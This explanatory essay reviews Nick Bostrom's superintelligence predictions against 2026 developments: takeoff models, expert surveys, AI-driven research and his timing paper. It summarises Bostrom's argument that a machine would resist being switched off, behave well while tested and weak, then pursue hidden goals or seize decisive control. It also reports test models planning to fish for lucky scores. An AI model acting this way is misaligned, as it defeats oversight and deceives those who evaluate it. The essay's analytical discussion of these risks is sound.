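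These results are more compatible than they seem, because a laboratory can double its pace by giving its researchers tireless AI assistants, even if the assistants can't yet invent a good method alone. But people and machines currently design new machines together, whereas in Bostrom's loop the machines do it themselves.

#### Would the loop explode?

That depends on whether each round of improvement is quicker than the last. Suppose the first takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before:

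1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Bostrom left open whether machines that improve themselves would do so faster and faster. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit into two years, however many there are. This is the "singularity" that Vinge had in mind. But if improvements get harder to find as quickly as the machines get better at finding them, every round takes a year and progress doesn't speed up.

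Some people now think they can predict the outcome. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment. Mowshowitz reads the evidence similarly, and stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

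Ord finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen. His median date for AI that could at least double the pace of science, or take over the world, is 2038. His 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a century away. He argues that writing code may not be what limits AI research, because someone also has to choose experiments, spot important conceptual problems and invent new designs. Even if machines could do all of that, growing complexity might make progress level off.

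Ord gave these views in July 2026, before the METR and TasteVal results. TasteVal weakens his point about choosing experiments, at least where someone else has set the problem, but his point about invention still looks strong. One doubling of the pace could be the start of an explosion or the effect of a useful new tool whose benefits later level off, so METR's finding can't show which is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports the same split among observers of the field, with some expecting full automation of AI research and others seeing a mundane extension of earlier practice.

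#### Were machines and people ever "roughly matched"?

Bostrom expected the period in which machines and humans are "roughly matched" to be brief. But machines have overtaken people at different times in different skills. They passed us at arithmetic many decades ago and at designing certain AI experiments in 2026, and they haven't yet passed us at the office tasks Hong used.

If AI keeps improving unevenly, a machine will reach human level overall only when it catches up in its weakest skill, and by then it will be far ahead in most others. The "brief" interval in which Bostrom expected machines and humans to be roughly matched might hardly exist. Uneven progress is a bigger problem for his order of events. He expected faster research to come after human-level AI, but AI can speed up research as soon as it has the few skills needed.

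### Is progress speeding up elsewhere?

Bostrom's third consequence is that cleverer researchers will get more research done. This has happened in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

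In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying large grids of numbers, an operation central to modern computing. In October it had published a method for multiplying two n-by-n grids in a number of steps that grows as n^2.25. The November paper proves that no method can have a smaller exponent, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. For grids with a million rows, going from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps about fivefold, ignoring constant factors that can make such methods impractical.

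Fuller doubted that machines would cope with "genuinely new problems", because they would rely on methods that people already had. Bostrom replied that a machine modelled on the brain would have every method people have, plus any new ones it found. Machines have since solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. That is a fair test of the disagreement, and Bostrom has won it, even though these machines were not copies of the brain.

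Mathematics is an unusually good case for him, however. A computer can check a proof, and no one has to grow cells or recruit patients. Elsewhere much of the work is waiting. If half the time in a project goes on experiments that no one can hurry, making the thinking 128 times as fast barely doubles the overall speed:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/128) ≈ 1.98

Claude's agents found an enzyme system in less than a day, but in early October, weeks after the announcement, nobody yet knew what the enzymes did.

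Gains from AI can also shrink between the work and the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. The mathematics makes the intellectual half of this claim easier to believe, but it is much weaker evidence about technologies that somebody has to build and test.

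### Are they agents, or even persons?

The fourth consequence contains three claims of very different strength. The first is that machines with general intelligence could take the initiative and make their own plans. This doesn't follow from generality alone, because a system could know about every subject and still only answer questions. It has come true because agents are useful, so companies build them. The two models in Epoch AI's test planned weeks of chip time without step-by-step instructions. They also planned to fish for lucky scores, which nobody had asked them to do, but they were still pursuing a goal that people had set.

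Bostrom's second claim is that economists might come to count such machines as labour, not capital. Capital is something a firm owns, such as a lathe, while labour is work that people do for pay. AI agents are still property, and their users pay the owner, but the agents increasingly do the work of employees. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That figure deserves some caution because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's models.

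The effect on the wider job market is much smaller. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and unemployment in November was 4.0 per cent. The count leaves out jobs that companies never created, and it may include cuts they would have made anyway. Still, it suggests that AI is replacing only some workers in some trades. This may be partly because, as Hong's results suggest, a model that falls short of an employer's standard can take over tasks more easily than a whole job.

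The third claim is that artificial minds are "perhaps more appropriately viewed as persons than machines". Planning and intelligence make something an agent, but most people would also want to know whether it can feel anything before calling it a person. The essay lacks a premise about this, and Bostrom told Jenkins that he had made no assertion about whether future machines would be conscious. He does see a moral problem if people can control what the machines want, because they might create a class of highly capable "slaves". He adds that the word may mislead if the machines want only to serve.

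Pope Leo XIV took the opposite side on personhood in October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. The practical worry is that a company whose system harmed someone could try to blame the system.

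MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, think that AI may produce "digital beings worthy of moral consideration", and that societies should start working out norms and laws about their rights. This is partly compatible with the Pope's position, because the law could protect a machine from cruelty while holding its owner liable for what it did, just as it protects animals without holding them responsible for anything. They disagree with the Pope more directly about whether societies should consider rights for machines at all.

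Fuller expected the question of personhood to depend on whether machines could solve problems that people had failed to solve. Machines have now done so, but neither the Pope's argument nor MacAskill and Moorhouse's depends on that.

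## How did Bostrom's view change in Superintelligence and after?

Bostrom's emphasis has changed more than his predicted dates for human-level AI. In 2014, much as in 2000, he thought it could well arrive by mid-century. But the essay is about whether machines will outsmart people, while *Superintelligence* is mostly about how people could keep control of them. By 2026 he was also arguing that more people would die if superintelligence took a long time to arrive, an argument that developed from what he wrote in 2000.

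### How have his dates moved?

Many of Bostrom's statements about timing sound like forecasts, but in several of them he only refuses to rule something out.

| Year | What Bostrom said | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | There is a "case" for superhuman AI by about 2033 | Argument for one side, no odds |
| 2000 | Nobody has grounds to dismiss greater-than-human AI within fifty years | Refusal to rule out |
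| 2000 | In *The World in 2050*, nobody has yet uploaded a human mind | Fiction |
| 2003 | Machines have a "substantial probability" of outsmarting humans within fifty years | Forecast, no number |
| 2008 | Superintelligence by 2033 is less likely than not | Forecast, upper limit only |
| 2014 | Human-level AI may have a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century | Cautious forecast, no number |
| 2025 | Superintelligence might arrive within a year or two | Refusal to rule out |
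| 2026 | Human-level AI might be 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away | Scenarios, no odds |

These statements are all compatible, since someone can think superintelligence by 2033 is less likely than not and still refuse to rule it out for next year. But in 2000 Bostrom was asking readers to take a fifty-year horizon seriously, and by 2025 the horizon was a year or two, which is a real change even without a stated probability.

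Bostrom had to set the dialogue in 2050, so it is weak evidence of what he believed, but the future it describes is close to the essay's. A betting market in the story gives better than even odds that someone will revive a frozen human brain, most likely by uploading it, by 2053, fifty years after *Futures* published the essay.

In 2026 Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist" in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*. They discussed whether superintelligence was worth the risk, not when it would come.

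### What did the experts expect?

In the essay, Bostrom had only a small circle of forecasters to cite. For the book he had a survey, which Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this, assuming that science continued without major disruption. These are the median answers:

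| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two Oxford conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All (31 per cent replied) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

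The definition is firmer than anything in the essay because it sets a test that a machine could pass or fail. It is still loose, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs most people do.

The Oxford conferences strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. Their attendees gave 42 per cent of the replies and were committed to general AI as a goal. The most-cited researchers gave a median of 2050, but 71 of the 100 didn't answer.

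In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wanted more probability on late dates. The median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey left only a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, and he thought this was too low even for 2100. He argued that AI researchers had a poor forecasting record and typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. The survey data give him some support. Twenty-eight people answered "never" when asked for their 90 per cent date, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the median. Counting them as very late dates would have made the median later.

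The first of the combined dates, 2022, passed without such a machine, as respondents had thought most likely. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That definition was stricter than the earlier one, and the researchers answered before the advances of the next three years. Toby Ord gave the interviewer Robert Wiblin a median of 2038, but this is one person's forecast for yet another threshold.

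Progress since 2014 makes Bostrom's extra caution look less necessary, though nobody can settle a disagreement about 2075 yet. For example, he wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, less than two years after the book came out.

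However, Bostrom underestimated the gap between understanding language and general human-level AI. He reported a common view that anyone who built an AI with an adult's understanding of language would already have general human-level AI, or be "a very short step" from it. Today's models handle language very well, but the step from there to doing a whole office job has turned out to be fairly long.

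### From growth curves to takeoff

The essay's dates are based on Moore's law. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises" or on past economic growth. He mainly means charts of world output, which some people use to predict a singularity. He isn't rejecting Moore's law, but computing power is now one consideration among several. He also argues that several routes lead to superintelligence, so blocking one would not prevent it.

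He also ranked the routes more clearly in the book than in the essay. He expected AI to come first and doubted that brain emulation would succeed within about fifteen years. He thought that even if emulation progressed quickly, researchers would probably use partial results to build a brain-like AI before anyone emulated a whole brain.

The experts also disagreed about which approaches might contribute most. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46 per cent of the Oxford group included whole brain emulation in their answers, but none of the most-cited authors did. Across all groups, 42 per cent included algorithms from neuroscience and 40 per cent included artificial neural networks. Other experts, like Bostrom, therefore expected more from neuroscience than it delivered.

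The book's main addition is a theory of what happens after human-level AI. Bostrom calls the passage from there to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed depends on a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system starts with an intelligence of 1, in arbitrary units, a human team supplies one unit of effort a year, and recalcitrance is 1, then the system gains one unit a year. It reaches 2 after one year and 4 after three.

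Now suppose that the machine does the work itself, with effort equal to its own intelligence. There are three simple cases:

- If recalcitrance stays at 1, growth is exponential. Intelligence reaches 2.7 after one year and 20 after three.
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and the system still gains one unit a year.
- If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Intelligence reaches 2 after six months and 10 after eleven, and goes to infinity at the end of the year.

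*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* derives the general form of the exponential and infinite cases. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the infinite case must stop applying at some point, but the machine could be far beyond human level by then. The three cases differ only in recalcitrance, which nobody knows how to measure in advance.

On this scale, the essay's fourteen years of repeated speed doublings fall at the slow end of a moderate takeoff. The calculation includes no feedback, because speed doubles every two years regardless of who designs the chips. Bostrom was also considering faster scenarios at the time. In *The World in 2050*, the betting market gives better than even odds that an upload will run a hundred times faster than a brain within two years of the first upload. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,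 wrote that the last stage might be "a matter of days rather than years".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. His survey respondents were more doubtful that the transition would be quick. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave 5 and 50 per cent.

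Part of his case is that a new human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the internet or by moving to much more hardware. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, objects that developers would probably have used both on the way to human level. This was a good prediction. Language models learned from a large part of the internet while they were still far below human level, and companies already buy enormous numbers of chips for them, so an AI that reaches human level can't make those same gains again.

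The rest of Bostrom's case depends on what he calls the crossover, the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. A useful tool can be far from that point. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes only slightly sooner. AI now helps its makers far more than that, but Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026, which suggests that people still did most of the improving even there.

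### Why would a superintelligence be dangerous?

In the essay, Bostrom discusses control over machines' goals in a single sentence, which begins with "if". In *Superintelligence*, it is the main subject. He argues there that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine could have a goal that people would find pointless or horrible.

He then argues that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips can both do more with extra computers, energy and raw materials. Both also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop them from reaching their goals. A superintelligence could therefore destroy humanity without hostility, because people were in the way or were using resources it could use for its own goals.

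Testing might not reveal the problem, because a machine that understood its situation could behave well while it was weak and pursue its real goal only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom considers confining the machine and limiting its abilities, but he expects such measures to be temporary. In the long run, people would have to give it goals that would be safe even if it became enormously powerful.

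Bostrom also argues that one project might gain a lead decisive enough to control the world. Critics have accused him of treating intelligence as a kind of magic. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the AI safety institute MIRI to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. The comparison shows that a large gap in intelligence can matter enormously. But chimpanzees have no allies of nearly human intelligence, whereas people facing one company's superintelligence might have a rival company's AI on their side.

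Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is relative to the takeoff. A company six months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff well before its rivals began. If the takeoff lasted five years, the company and its rivals would go through most of it at the same time. In 2026 Bostrom described the current lead as a small number of months and said it was unclear who had it. With a lead that short, one project could still win decisively, but only if the takeoff were quite fast.

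Bostrom had already described most of the worry in *Superintelligence* (2014) in his 2003 ethics paper, which dates from the year that *Futures* printed the essay. In the paper, he repeats the essay's points about easy copying, faster research and machines as agents, and adds that such machines "need not have humanlike motives". He describes a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and resists any attempt to change its goal. He says designers must give a superintelligence friendly motives because it might become too powerful to stop. The book adds the general argument about resources and a much longer account of why choosing the right goal is hard.

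Bostrom was more worried than many of the experts he surveyed. On average, respondents gave a "bad" or "extremely bad" long-run outcome a combined chance of about one in three. The average chance they gave an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning existential catastrophe, was 18 per cent overall and 8 per cent among the most-cited authors. He thought very good and very bad outcomes were both likelier than the respondents did.

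### Would slowing down make it safer?

Of the commentators in *Futures*, Rakesh Kapoor objected most directly to building such machines. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and said it had no link to human moral or spiritual values. He asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day, or do anything about climate change and war. His complaint about values is close to Bostrom's later claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

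Bostrom answered that AI would be hugely valuable if it helped even slightly with one of those problems, and that superintelligence had a better chance than almost any other technology of solving them all. He granted that the risks were considerable, but wrote that even if they outweighed the benefits, it was "very far from obvious" that trying to slow AI down would reduce the risks.

Neil, a philosopher in *The World in 2050*, had gone further. One guest wants a moratorium on uploading and some AI research, but Neil gets the last word and compares humanity to someone crossing a road, who must not stop in the middle. He wants greater-than-human intelligence soon, as a defence against nanotechnology, and laments that more than a hundred thousand people die every day. Neil isn't necessarily speaking for Bostrom, but both arguments return in Bostrom's later work.

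Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the daily toll at 170,000 and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If failure kills everybody at once with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when:

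(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk faster than people die. In the paper's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In the model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19 per cent. If the risk halves each year, the best time is after just under four years, when it is about 3 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately at 50 per cent, because waiting would reduce the risk too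 little.

Bostrom then adds that discounting the distant future can lengthen the wait, while a better quality of life after success shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after human-level AI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore concludes that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

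This develops the doubt he expressed to Kapoor. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, drive work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He is less worried about a leading company pausing while it is ahead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But a lead of a few months allows only a short pause. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubts that competition will allow one.

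In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI but finds the paper alarming. He objects that it leaves out future generations, and that most people care about more than their own life expectancy. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

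The model's arithmetic supports the complaint about values. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A machine certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the test, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Very few people would accept that bargain, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters, even for those alive now.

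In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one defender said that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. This is reasonable, and Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But including future people could reverse the paper's conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. He had planned a similar analysis for the new paper, but in the preface to the forum version he leaves it for future work that "might never get done".
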